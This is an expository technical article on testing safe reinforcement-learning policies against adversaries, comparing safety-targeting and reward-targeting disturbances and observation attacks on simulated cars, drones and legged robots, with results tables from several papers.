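An agent can be in an allowed state and already be certain to break the constraint. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall. A slippery road can reduce the braking to 4 metres per second squared, which raises the stopping distance to 50 metres. At 45 metres from the wall, the car can then stop in time only if the road is dry.

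The robust invariant set contains the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraints forever, whatever the bounded disturbance. In terms of the best possible safety value, it is

$$S^{*}=\{x : V_h^{*}(x)\ge 0\}.$$

Oh and colleagues call it the maximal robust safe set, and Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) call it the viability kernel in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. A single policy has to work against every permitted disturbance, without the agent knowing beforehand which one is coming.

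A particular policy $\pi$ also has its own robust invariant set, $S^{\pi}$, which may be smaller. With $S_h$ for the set of all allowed states, Li and colleagues show that

$$S^{\pi}\subseteq S^{*}\subseteq S_h .$$

On the integer line, $S^{*}$ is the whole allowed region, $x\le 3$, because even at 3 the agent can play −1 and cancel the worst push. Policy B has the same set. Policy A's set is empty, because a steady upward push takes $x$ to 4 from any allowed starting point.

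The set determines which actions are safe at each position. At 3 the only safe action is −1, at 2 the safe actions are −1 and 0, and at 1 or below all three are safe. B follows these restrictions and A doesn't. No policy that follows them can have a higher long-run reward than B from the same start, either with no adversary or against the performance adversary. A earns 1 more per step than B in those two tests, so staying safe on this line means giving up that much reward.

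If a slope pushes the agent up one more cell whenever it is at 3, the agent's −1 can no longer cancel both the slope and the adversary. The robust invariant set shrinks to $x\le 2$, even though the constraint function is still $3-x$ and position 3 is still allowed. Without a disturbance, the agent could stay at 3 forever by playing −1 against the slope, so an analysis that ignored disturbances would still count 3 as safe. Li and colleagues criticize the earlier work that brought reachability into reinforcement learning for ignoring disturbances when computing the invariant set.

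The slope also makes policy B unsafe. The safety adversary pushes it from 2 to 3, where the slope and the next push take it to 4. With no adversary and under the performance adversary, B never reaches 3, so its results are unchanged and neither test reveals the problem. A safe policy has to turn back one cell earlier, playing +1 at $x\le 0$, 0 at 1 and −1 at $x\ge 2$. Its long-run reward is 1 with no adversary and 0 under the performance adversary, one less than B's in each case.

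Oh and colleagues correct a task policy while it runs, using a filter that changes an action if the worst disturbance could make the safety value fall too far in one step. They tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, against a disturbance trained to make the robot fail. The robot stayed safe in 16 per cent of 50 trials with the task policy alone, in 38 per cent with a filter that stepped in only at the last moment, and in every trial with their own filter.

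### What one adversary's result implies about the other

The safety value is a minimum over every adversary within the budget. So for any particular adversary $\mu$,

$$\min_{t\ge 0}h(x_t)\;\ge\;V_h^{\pi}(x).$$

If the right-hand side is at least 0, the agent never breaks the constraint, whichever $\mu$ it faces. This $\mu$ can be the performance adversary, since it has the same disturbances available, or it can be a random wind or no disturbance at all.

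Li and colleagues prove this one step at a time. Inside a robust invariant set, the policy takes only actions whose safety value is non-negative under every permitted disturbance. The next state is therefore also in the set, and the same argument applies again. Because the argument covers every permitted disturbance at every step, it also holds for an adversary that remembers the past or changes strategy midway.

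The implication holds only if the two adversaries have the same channel and budget. If the performance adversary could play −2 or +2 on the integer line, B's safety against pushes of size 1 would not guarantee its safety against that adversary. The implication also requires the safety adversary to find the worst disturbance, and the trained adversary that a tester usually has may not have found it. If a badly trained safety adversary pushed downwards, policy A would appear safe.

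The converse does not hold, because a policy that stays safe under the performance adversary has faced only one disturbance strategy, selected for its effect on reward. Policy A, for example, stays safe under the performance adversary, with a lowest $h$ of 1, but violates the constraint on its first step against the safety adversary.

Satisfying the safety constraint doesn't guarantee high reward either. B satisfies its constraint against every adversary, but its reward ranges from 1 to 3 depending on the adversary. Measuring B's reward only under the safety adversary would give 3, three times its worst-case reward. The performance adversary gives the correct figure because it causes the lowest reward that any permitted adversary can, which is a lower bound on the reward against all of them. In the table, this minimum is 2 for A and 1 for B. A benchmark therefore needs both adversaries to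 support worst-case claims about both safety and reward.

### When the two adversaries agree

The adversaries push in opposite directions on the integer line because reward rises towards the boundary. If the reward were $-x$ instead, the performance adversary would also push the agent as high as possible. Both adversaries would then play +1 at every step, holding policy A at 4 and policy B at 3, so a tester who ran both would learn little from the second. The definitions would still differ, because the safety adversary could stop once it had caused the worst violation, while the performance adversary would have to keep pushing.

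How much the two adversaries differ depends on the task. If the agent loses reward whenever it gets into danger, a performance adversary will find many of the dangerous disturbances. If risky behavior such as driving fast or cutting corners earns more reward, the same adversary will tend to push the agent away from danger.

*Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a chase game that is close to the aligned case. A defender tries to catch an attacker before it reaches its destination. The attacker's moves are the disturbance, and Hu and colleagues compute them from a reachability value, which depends on whether the attacker can get through without being caught. They train the defender on an ordinary reward: 200 for a capture, −200 if the attacker gets through, and a deduction for the distance between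 the two.

This attacker's objective makes it a safety adversary if the constraint is that it must never reach the destination uncaught. It isn't strictly a performance adversary because it doesn't minimise the defender's sum of rewards, although the defender loses 200 in reward when it gets through. The name should depend on what an adversary minimises, because almost any strong disturbance will lower the reward somewhat and bring the system closer to violating some constraint.

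Hu and colleagues could compute this attacker directly because the game has only four dimensions. Such calculations use a grid over all states, which becomes impractical above about six dimensions. For a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) whose state has 12 dimensions, they computed disturbances from only the part of the state that mattered most for the task. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DRAC, instead trains a neural network for each adversary. The safety adversary learns to lower the estimated safety value of a separate policy trained only for safety, and the performance adversary learns to lower the estimated return of the policy that does the task.

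### One adversary for a combined value

Some methods train a single adversary against a mixture of reward and safety. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, has an adversary that changes the probabilities of the next state, within a set distance of an estimated model. It minimises

$$R_{\mu}-\lambda\,(C_{\mu}-d),$$

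where $R_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected return against adversary $\mu$, $C_{\mu}$ its expected total cost, $d$ the cost limit and $\lambda$ the weight from the Lagrangian method. Bossens was improving on an algorithm that prepared the agent for the worst return or the worst cost, but not for the two together. In tests on inventory management and navigation, the best overall results came from combining this objective with an adversary that grows stronger gradually.

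The integer line shows how this adversary's behavior depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the reward is the original $x$ with no slope, each step spent above 3 has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. In the long run, holding policy A at 2 gives a combined value of 2 per step, and holding it at 4 gives $4-\lambda$. The adversary therefore pushes up only if $\lambda$ is greater than 2. At $\lambda=1$ it pushes down, and the tester records no violations, even though pushing up would send the policy over the boundary immediately. At $\lambda=3$ it finds the violation but no longer finds A's worst reward, because A earns 4 per step while breaking the rule.

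No permitted disturbance causes any cost under policy B, so the combined adversary attacks the reward whatever the weight. The same program, with the same $\lambda$, can therefore be a performance adversary for one policy and nearly a safety adversary for another. A benchmark that uses it should report $\lambda$ and shouldn't treat a low cost as evidence of worst-case safety.

Even with a very large $\lambda$, the combined adversary is not quite a safety adversary as Li and colleagues define one, because a cost of 1 per bad step counts violations, while the safety value measures the deepest one. If each adversary could cause either ten steps at position 4 or one step at position 9, the combined adversary would choose the ten steps, and the safety adversary would choose the single step, where $h$ is −6.

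A combined adversary also can't do as much damage as two separate ones. For any $\lambda\ge 0$,

$$\min_{\mu}\big(R_{\mu}-\lambda C_{\mu}\big)\;\ge\;\min_{\mu}R_{\mu}-\lambda\max_{\mu}C_{\mu}.$$

The left side has a single adversary that must compromise between the quantities, while the right side has a separate adversary for each. For policy A at $\lambda=3$, the left side is 1 per step and the right side is $2-3=-1$. Ganguly and colleagues identified this difficulty for Lagrangian methods.

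Their remedy, the large fixed penalty for violations, still uses a single adversary. On the integer line, this adversary pushes A over the boundary and B down to 1, so it attacks the constraint when it can cause a violation and the reward when it can't. It is a sensible opponent for training, but testing with it never measures the worst reward of a policy whose constraint it can break. Rao and colleagues also use a single disturbance, which minimises a joint value in which the safety value caps the reward.

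## Why lowering reward can leave constraints intact and raising it can break them

On the integer line, the push that lowered policy A's reward kept it away from the boundary, while the push that raised its reward made it violate its constraint. Liu and colleagues argue that this happens in any task where unsafe behaviour brings higher reward, and they built an attacker that tries to increase the agent's reward. Their attackers slightly falsify the agent's observations at each step instead of pushing it, so the agent acts on a false reading while the environment's next state still depends on the true one.

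Suppose nothing pushes policy A on the integer line any more, so that $x'=x+u$, but an attacker can shift its position reading by 1 in either direction. Without an attack, A moves up to 3 and stays there. If the reading is always 1 too low, A reads 2 when it is at 3, moves up to 4, reads 3 and stays. Its reward per step rises from 3 to 4, and it breaks the constraint at every step from then on. If the reading is always 1 too high, A stops at 2, where it gets less reward but satisfies the constraint.

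### Temptation

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ stays within the limit $d$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A tempting policy is one that earns more than that:

$$J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi^*).$$

Liu and colleagues call a problem tempting if it has at least one such policy.

Every tempting policy breaks the constraint. If one of them had a cost within the limit, it would be feasible and have a higher return than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ would not be optimal. This follows only from the definition of "optimal", so it holds for any robot and any task.

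Liu and colleagues treat the attacked agent as a different policy. An attacker $\nu$ replaces the true state $x$ with a false reading $\nu(x)$, so the agent follows the policy $\pi\circ\nu$, which does at $x$ what $\pi$ would do at $\nu(x)$. If the attack raises the return of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so that $J_r(\pi^*\circ\nu)>J_r(\pi^*)$, then $\pi^*\circ\nu$ is a tempting policy and its expected cost must exceed $d$.

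A drop in reward is not enough to conclude that an attack has made the agent unsafe. A car earns little reward if it crashes, but also if it stands still, which is safe.

The argument has gaps in practice. It assumes that the attack budget is large enough to raise the return, without showing how large that is. It puts no lower bound on the violation, so the cost could exceed the limit by only a tiny amount. It also starts from an optimal policy, which training rarely produces. If the best safe policy earns 100 and the trained one earns 90, an attack could raise the trained policy's return to 95 without violating the constraint.

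If no policy earns more than $\pi^*$, no false reading can raise its reward, so an attack that seeks to raise reward has no effect. Liu and colleagues exclude such problems because ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores the constraint, would solve them. Whether a problem is tempting depends partly on the cost limit, since a high enough limit makes every policy feasible.

### The optimal policy uses its whole cost limit

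Liu and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The proof requires a larger class of policies, in which the agent has an extra input of 0 or 1. The agent draws this input at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so it can follow one policy in some episodes and another in the rest.

An invented example shows why this matters. Let the limit be 5, and suppose that the optimal policy had a cost of 1 and a return of 100. Some tempting policy $\pi'$ has a cost of 41 and a return of 140. An agent that follows $\pi'$ in a fraction $\alpha$ of its episodes uses up the limit exactly when

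$$\alpha=\frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi^*)}=\frac{5-1}{41-1}=0.1 .$$

The mixture has a cost of 5 and a return of 104. It is feasible and has a higher return than the supposed optimum, which was therefore not optimal. The same construction works whenever the cost is below the limit.

Without the enlarged class, the result can fail. If the agent had to choose one of these two policies without mixing them, the best feasible one would have a cost of 1. In a finite problem with discounting, the enlargement is unnecessary because a policy that randomises its action at every step can match the expected reward and cost of any such mixture. Liu and colleagues remark that the enlargement is often unnecessary for a different reason. In most environments, the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly $d$. Connectedness alone does not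 prove their point, because that policy need not be the best feasible one.

Four of the six policies in their experiments had average costs of 1.3 or less, against a limit of 5, so they were not on this boundary. They could still be physically close to breaking the constraint. For example, a car that always drives at 99 per cent of its speed limit has a cost of 0, but a small error in its speed reading can take it over the limit.

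### Four attackers

All four attackers choose a false reading $\tilde x$ from a set $B_\epsilon(x)$ around the true state. In the experiments, each number in the observation could change by at most the attack budget $\epsilon$.

The maximum-reward attacker looks for the $\nu$ with the highest $J_r(\pi\circ\nu)$, and the maximum-cost attacker for the $\nu$ with the highest $J_c(\pi\circ\nu)$. In practice, Liu and colleagues compute a false reading at each step from the policy's Q-functions, one for reward and one for cost:

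$$\nu_{\mathrm{MR}}(x)=\arg\max_{\tilde x\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde x)}\big[Q_r^{\pi}(x,u)\big]$$

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}(x)=\arg\max_{\tilde x\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde x)}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(x,u)\big].$$

The agent picks its action from the false reading $\tilde x$, but the Q-function scores that action in the true state $x$. The program starts $\tilde x$ at the true reading, moves it step by step in the direction that raises the score, and returns it to $B_\epsilon(x)$ whenever it leaves.

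These formulas are approximations, because $Q_r^\pi$ and $Q_c^\pi$ assume that the agent will see true readings from the next step on, whereas the attacker will falsify later readings too. The practical attackers therefore choose each falsification as if it were the only one, and they rely on neural-network estimates that may be wrong.

The other two attackers start from a method that Zhang and colleagues designed in 2020 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The maximum action difference (MAD) attacker chooses the reading that changes the agent's behaviour most:

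$$\nu_{\mathrm{MAD}}(x)=\arg\max_{\tilde x\in B_\epsilon(x)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|\tilde x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The formula contains neither reward nor cost. A trained policy's usual action is generally a good one, so a very different action tends to lower the reward.

The adaptive MAD attacker, which Liu and colleagues added as a stronger baseline, uses the same falsification but only in risky states:

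$$\nu_{\mathrm{AMAD}}(x)=\begin{cases}\nu_{\mathrm{MAD}}(x) & \text{if } V_c^{\pi}(x)\ge\xi\\ x & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $V_c^\pi(x)$ is the expected future cost from $x$ and $\xi$ is a threshold. They set the threshold so that the attacker acted in the riskiest tenth of states.

The integer line shows why this could help. Policy A starts at 2, where it would normally play +1. A MAD attacker that measures the plain difference between actions reports position 3, so A plays 0 and stays at 2 permanently, below the boundary it would otherwise have reached. An adaptive attacker that acts only at 3 lets A reach 3 first. Reporting 2 or 4 then changes A's action by the same amount, but only reporting 2 sends A over the boundary.

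The maximum-reward attacker tries to raise reward, while a performance adversary tries to lower it. Its objective also leaves out the constraint, so by objective it is neither a performance adversary nor a safety adversary. In a tempting problem it can still act as a safety adversary in effect, because any return above the optimum requires exceeding the cost limit. The maximum-cost attacker is closer to a safety adversary in its objective as well, although it maximizes the total cost of an episode instead of looking for the lowest $h(x)$.

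### Effectiveness and stealth

Liu and colleagues score an attack by what it does to cost and to reward:

$$J_E(\nu,\pi)=J_c(\pi\circ\nu)-J_c(\pi),\qquad J_S(\nu,\pi)=J_r(\pi\circ\nu)-J_r(\pi).$$

An attack is effective if $J_E>0$ and stealthy if $J_S\ge 0$. The threshold for effectiveness is low, since an attack that raises the average cost from 0 to 1 under a limit of 5 counts as effective even though the policy still meets its constraint.

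Stealth here means that someone watching only the task reward would see no drop. Liu and colleagues argue that operators can often monitor progress continuously, but can't detect a collision until it happens. They considered treating a rise in reward as suspicious too, but decided that operators usually set a minimum for performance and no maximum. Operators may therefore not suspect a fault in a car that arrives early, as they would in one that arrives late.

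Two later papers change the definition of stealth. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) allows a fixed loss of reward before an attack stops being stealthy, which seems closer to how a real alarm would work. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) measures progress from the falsified readings, so the monitor gets the same false information as the agent, which makes stealth much easier. On one driving task, the paper's strongest attack used only readings that appeared to show better progress than the true ones, yet just 4.8 per cent of runs reached the goal at the largest budget.

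### Attacks on undefended policies

The main experiments, which first appeared in 2022, use three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") on two tasks. Both tasks are designed to be tempting, meaning that a robot can earn more reward by violating the safety constraints. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target. It incurs a cost of 1 at each step outside a corridor and another 1 at each step above a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving fast along a circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step outside that region.

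Liu and colleagues trained the policies using PPO with a Lagrangian weight adjusted by a PID controller, without defence against attacks. They ran five seeds with 50 episodes each. The attack budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each cell shows average reward, then average cost.

| Task | No attack | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
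| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

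Car-Run fits the theory best. Adaptive MAD raised the cost from 0.16 to 3.7, still within the limit of 5. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks both raised the cost to about 184 in episodes of 200 steps, and also raised the reward from 561 to about 625. The car was presumably speeding for most of each run, which also brought it closer to the target.

By contrast, MAD lowered both the reward and the cost on Car-Run, to 501 and 0.04. On Car-Circle, it cut the reward by more than half and left the average cost just under the limit. Videos on the Liu and colleagues project page show the Car-Circle car driving badly but staying inside the safe region. Even random noise within the same budget harmed safety more than MAD did, with costs of 16.7 on Car-Run and 29.6 on Car-Circle.

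MAD tends to lower reward but does not directly minimise it, so Liu and colleagues also ran an attacker that does. This attacker is a performance adversary that works through the observations. It cut the reward to 497 on Car-Run, 265 on Drone-Run, 498 on Ant-Run and 68 on Ant-Circle, a loss of 11 to 64 per cent. The highest average cost under this attack was 1.2, on Ant-Circle, where the policy's cost was 4.5 without an attack. On these four tasks, a tester who attacked only the reward would have seen a drop in performance and no safety problem. The published results for this attacker leave out Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the two tasks where the other attacks gave the least clear-cut results.

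Liu and colleagues found the same weakness beyond PPO, in car policies from three other safe learning methods. All had average costs close to zero before the attacks. FOCOPS policies reached costs of 25 to 49 under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. Policies from a Lagrangian version of SAC reached 159 to 168 on Car-Run at the highest randomness setting tested. CVPO, which alternates between finding a better feasible behaviour and fitting the policy to it, reached 98 on Car-Circle under the maximum-cost attack. Training against these attackers reduces the damage considerably, although it usually lowers reward somewhat.

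### Where the results depart from the theory

The maximum-reward attack was stealthy on four of the six tasks in the table. On Car-Circle, it raised the cost to 89 but lowered the reward from 447 to 296. On Drone-Circle, the reward fell from 707 to 122, so anyone monitoring the reward would have noticed the drop.

A true maximum-reward attacker could never lower the reward below the 707 earned without an attack, because it is free to report the true state at every step. The practical attacker must have failed at its own objective on both tasks, either because it doesn't plan beyond one falsification or because its estimate of $Q_r^\pi$ was poor.

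The maximum-cost attacker failed in the same way. On Drone-Circle it caused a cost of 24.1, compared with 29.0 for adaptive MAD and 42.0 for plain MAD. A true maximum-cost attacker would have caused at least as much cost as any other attack with the same budget. Costs varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 30 for the maximum-cost attack, so the exact order of the attacks on this task is uncertain.

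Early crashes might explain some of this. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that an attack which ends an episode early can do more damage yet produce a lower total cost. They therefore also report the cost per step and how often episodes end early. Liu and colleagues' tables give only totals per episode. A drone that crashed after 50 of its 300 steps would have a low reward and perhaps a modest cost. That would fit the Drone-Circle results, but the totals aren't enough to confirm that drones crashed early.

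The same shortcoming changes the meaning of the paper's most surprising result, that the maximum-reward attack was at least as strong as the maximum-cost attack. An exact maximum-cost attacker would, by definition, raise cost at least as much as any other attacker, but on Ant-Run the maximum-reward attack caused almost twice as much cost as the maximum-cost one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks depend heavily on the quality of the two Q-functions. The cost Q-function was probably the less accurate one, because a policy that rarely violates its constraint provides few examples of what leads to a violation. With the CVPO policies, however, the maximum-cost attack was stronger on both car tasks.

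MAD does not always leave the constraint intact. It raised the cost to 48.3 on Drone-Run without lowering the reward, and on Drone-Circle it harmed safety more than any other attack in the table. Plain MAD caused a higher cost than adaptive MAD on three of the six tasks, although Liu and colleagues describe the adaptive version as more effective. Adaptive MAD acts in only a tenth of states, so it has fewer chances to do harm, and a drone may be easy to destabilise in any state.

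The table suggests that attacks that lower reward are unreliable tests of safety, since they caused almost no violations on some tasks and many on others. An attack aimed at cost or at higher reward pushed every policy well over its limit, but it was not the worst attack on Drone-Circle.

### Later tests

Three 2026 papers from a group at the University of Notre Dame use these attackers as baselines. The most direct comparison comes from Jiang and colleagues, who attacked policies from four methods (PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, CVPO and FOCOPS) on two tasks. In PointGoal, a robot must reach a goal without entering a hazard, and in CarCircle, a car must circle without hitting a wall. They recorded the share of runs with a violation. The attacker had no access to the policy under test, so the researchers computed the attacks on a substitute network and transferred them.

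At a budget of 0.15, the violation rates across the four methods were:

| Attack | PointGoal | CarCircle |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cost | 24–42% | 47–54% |
| Maximum reward | 21–32% | 22–28% |
| Trained reward-lowering adversary | 15–19% | 11–14% |
| MAD | 12–15% | 9–10% |

For every method and task, both of Liu and colleagues' attacks caused more violations than the trained reward-lowering adversary and MAD. Seeking reward therefore broke constraints more often than lowering it, even with different policies and tasks and a much weaker attacker. The maximum-cost attack caused more violations than the maximum-reward attack in all eight combinations of method and task, so the near-tie between them did not reappear. The maximum-cost attack also beat Jiang and colleagues' own attack with the same level of access.

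The design may exaggerate the gap. Jiang and colleagues restricted the reward-lowering attacks to false readings that met their stealth requirement. These attacks therefore could not make progress towards the goal look worse, which is an awkward restriction for attacks meant to harm performance.

They also offer an explanation of why lowering reward can fail to break the constraint. Some of their policies learned from a reward equal to the smaller of two numbers, one for progress towards the goal and one for the safety margin. Suppose the robot is still 3 metres from its goal, which counts as −3, and 1 metre from the nearest hazard, which counts as +1. The reward is then −3. An attacker can lower it just by delaying the robot, and moving the robot towards the hazard doesn't affect the reward until the robot is more than 3 metres inside the hazard.

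The other two papers also suggest, less directly, that the original attackers fall short of the worst case. Fan and colleagues attacked policies that Liu and colleagues had released, along with a driving policy. Their attacker saw only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour per policy and trained its own models from those and from practice in a copy of the task. In seven of 15 combinations of task and budget, it still caused more cost than the attacks that had access to the policy's own Q-functions. Zhu and colleagues study teams of agents in which an attacker falsifies the observations of a few members. They report much higher costs than under existing attacks, with the team's reward preserved. Their attack accounts for the unaffected agents' attempts to compensate, which single-agent attacks ignore.

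The clearest exception to this pattern is a cart-and-pole task. Jiang and colleagues trained a controller to keep the cart within 0.4 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of upright for five seconds. The pole also had to become almost vertical within the first two seconds and stay that way for one second. The controller gains no extra reward in this task by letting the pole fall. At attack budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, every run succeeded under every attack. At 0.03, every run failed under an adversary trained to lower the reward, while 54 per cent still succeeded under the attack aimed at the constraints. Success required meeting the whole specification, so in some of the failed runs the pole may have stayed up but taken too long to become vertical.

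## What an attacker can change, know and spend

A small increase in the attack budget changed the outcome in that cart-and-pole task, so an objective alone doesn't describe an adversary. A test also has to specify which part of the system the adversary can disturb (its channel), what it knows about the policy, and how much disturbance it may apply.

### Channels

The attackers in Liu and colleagues' work change the policy's observations. An attacker on the action channel changes the command after the policy chooses it. For example, the policy might output a push of 0.6 while the motor receives 0.3. A physical force acts directly on the body and can push parts that no motor controls, such as the top of the pole. In Li and colleagues' cart task, the adversary pushes along the same line as the agent, so its force works like a change to the action, unless the software clips the changed action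 to between −1 and 1.

A tester can also change the model's parameters, such as the cart's mass or the pole's length, typically for a whole episode. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests what it calls "model uncertainty" by replacing the agent's action with random noise, with a probability of up to 0.2. It compares such tests to a robot whose weight has changed. The comparison is loose, because extra weight alters the robot's response in the same way at every step, while the noise replaces only some actions, at random.

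The last channel is the behaviour of other agents. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) train an opponent that can harm a policy only by acting in the same environment, for example in a sumo match between two simulated robots. The opponent is a performance adversary, since it aims to make the policy do badly at its task. They argue that attacks through the other channels require access that outsiders seldom have, such as control of a car's sensors or a game company's servers. Their own attacker still needs some access, because it sees the policy's observations.

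### Equal numbers in different channels

Suppose a tester runs the cart twice, each time with an adversary budget of 0.05. In the first test, the adversary pushes the cart with 5 per cent of the agent's full strength. In the second, it falsifies the pole's angle by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), a quarter of the permitted lean of 0.2 radians.

The push adds 0.05 to the force on the cart whatever the policy does. The effect of the false reading depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the angle. If the policy's push includes a term $k\theta$, the false reading changes that push by

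$$\Delta u = k\,\Delta\theta = 0.05\,k .$$

With $k=2$ the change is 0.1. With $k=10$ it is 0.5, equal to the strongest push Li and colleagues allow their adversary. If the agent is already pushing at full strength, the false reading may change nothing, but a real push would still move the cart.

The agent can also see the effect of a real push and correct it, but a steady false reading hides the error. If the angle always reads 0.05 too low, an agent that keeps the reading at zero holds the pole at a lean of 0.05. To hold it there, the cart has to keep accelerating at about $9.8\times 0.05\approx 0.5$ metres per second squared. From rest, it would travel 2 metres in just under three seconds. An agent that also tracks its position could stop this, but only by letting the angle reading move away from zero.

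Equal budgets can also be misleading within a single channel. Observation attacks usually apply one budget to every number in the observation, so 0.05 means radians for the angle and metres for the position. If the designer switched the angle to degrees and kept the same budget, the attack on the angle would be 57 times weaker. Fan and colleagues apply their budgets to the raw readings, so they choose them task by task, using 0.003 to 0.007 for a driving task and 0.05 to 0.20 for most of the others. A fairer comparison would base each budget on the physical system, for instance on the angle sensor's known error and the strongest gust the cart is likely to meet.

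### Knowledge

An attacker with full access has the policy's network and can compute its gradients, which tell it how a small change in the input would change the action. It may also have the value estimates from training. A deployed controller doesn't need those estimates to run, so somebody who steals the controller may not get them. An attacker with less access can only send the policy inputs and record its outputs, which are called queries. With less still, it has only recordings of the policy, or a similar one, at work. Fan and colleagues compare what the main observation attacks need:

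| Attack | Gradients | Value estimates | Queries | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | No | No | None |
| MAD | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Maximum cost, maximum reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Stand-in network copied from the policy's answers | No | No | Yes | None |
| Recorded demonstrations | No | No | No | Practice in a copy of the task |

Testers normally have full access to their own policy. Limiting the attacker's access makes sense for estimating what an outsider could do, but not for finding the worst disturbance within a budget. Zhu and colleagues give their attacker full access because they want to find that worst disturbance.

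### Size, duration and links between steps

The usual budget limits the size of the disturbance $p_t$ at each step, $\|p_t\|\le\epsilon$. A test can also limit how many steps the adversary may disturb. This second limit restricts a performance adversary more than a safety adversary, because a safety attack can be brief.

A limit on size alone lets the disturbance reverse completely from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues object that a wind which blows hard to the southeast will not blow to the northwest a moment later. They add a limit on the change between successive disturbances:

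$$\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

In most of the tests, $\bar\epsilon$ is a fifth of $\epsilon$. If the cart's angle reading can be wrong by up to 0.05, the error can change by only 0.01 per step, so it takes at least ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. Once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$, the limit on change per step has no effect, because two disturbances within the size limit can't differ by more than $2\epsilon$.

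Liang and colleagues tested trained walking and running robots, measuring only reward. For one existing robust policy, the attack did the most damage at a limit of $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and became weaker as they loosened the limit. A perfect adversary would never do worse under a looser limit, since loosening it only adds options. They attribute the result to the tighter limit leaving fewer attacks to search through, which makes it easier for training to find a good one. If so, the attacks found under looser limits were well short of the worst case.

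### TCRL and linked attacks on constraints

*TCRL* applies linked disturbances to policies with a cost limit. The attacker falsifies observations using the policy's own Q-functions, and it targets both reward and cost by looking for the action with the lowest value of

$$Q_r^{\pi}(x,u)-\lambda\,Q_c^{\pi}(x,u),\qquad \lambda<1 .$$

The limit on change grows during the attack:

$$\bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\| ,\qquad 0<\alpha<1 .$$

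An attacker that always uses its full size budget $\epsilon$ raises the limit by $\alpha\epsilon$ per step, so the limit reaches $2\epsilon$ within $2/\alpha$ steps. With a hypothetical $\alpha$ of 0.1, one disturbance would no longer restrict the next after 20 steps.

To defend the policy, TCRL computes the range of actions the policy could take given any false reading within $\epsilon$, and trains against the action with the highest cost. This also covers unlinked disturbances. Two further conditions make the agent's rewards harder to predict from its past rewards.

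The experiments used a ball and a car on the Circle and Run tasks, with ten seeds and 50 episodes each. The table gives the average cost for TCRL and for a policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker.

| Task | TCRL, linked attack | Other policy, linked attack | TCRL, maximum-cost attack | Other policy, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 3.8 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Ball-Run | 1.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
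| Car-Circle | 2.4 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Each policy did better against the kind of attack it had trained for. The paper claims that TCRL cuts cost by up to 190.77 times. This figure comes from Car-Run, where TCRL had a cost of 0.18 and a policy trained on random noise had a cost of 34.52. The policy in the table had a cost of 0.36 there, so the practical difference between it and TCRL is tiny.

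The linked attacker also seems to have failed against TCRL. It was meant to lower the reward, but the reward rose on all four tasks, from 760 to 900 on Car-Run, and the cost rose by less than 4. Judging by episode totals, and with $\lambda$ below 1, the attacker would have come closer to its objective by reporting the true state throughout, which its budget allowed. The paper attributes the higher reward to TCRL's cautious strategy. Whatever the reason, TCRL's low costs under this attacker are weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case, and the older maximum-cost attack harmed it more on every task.

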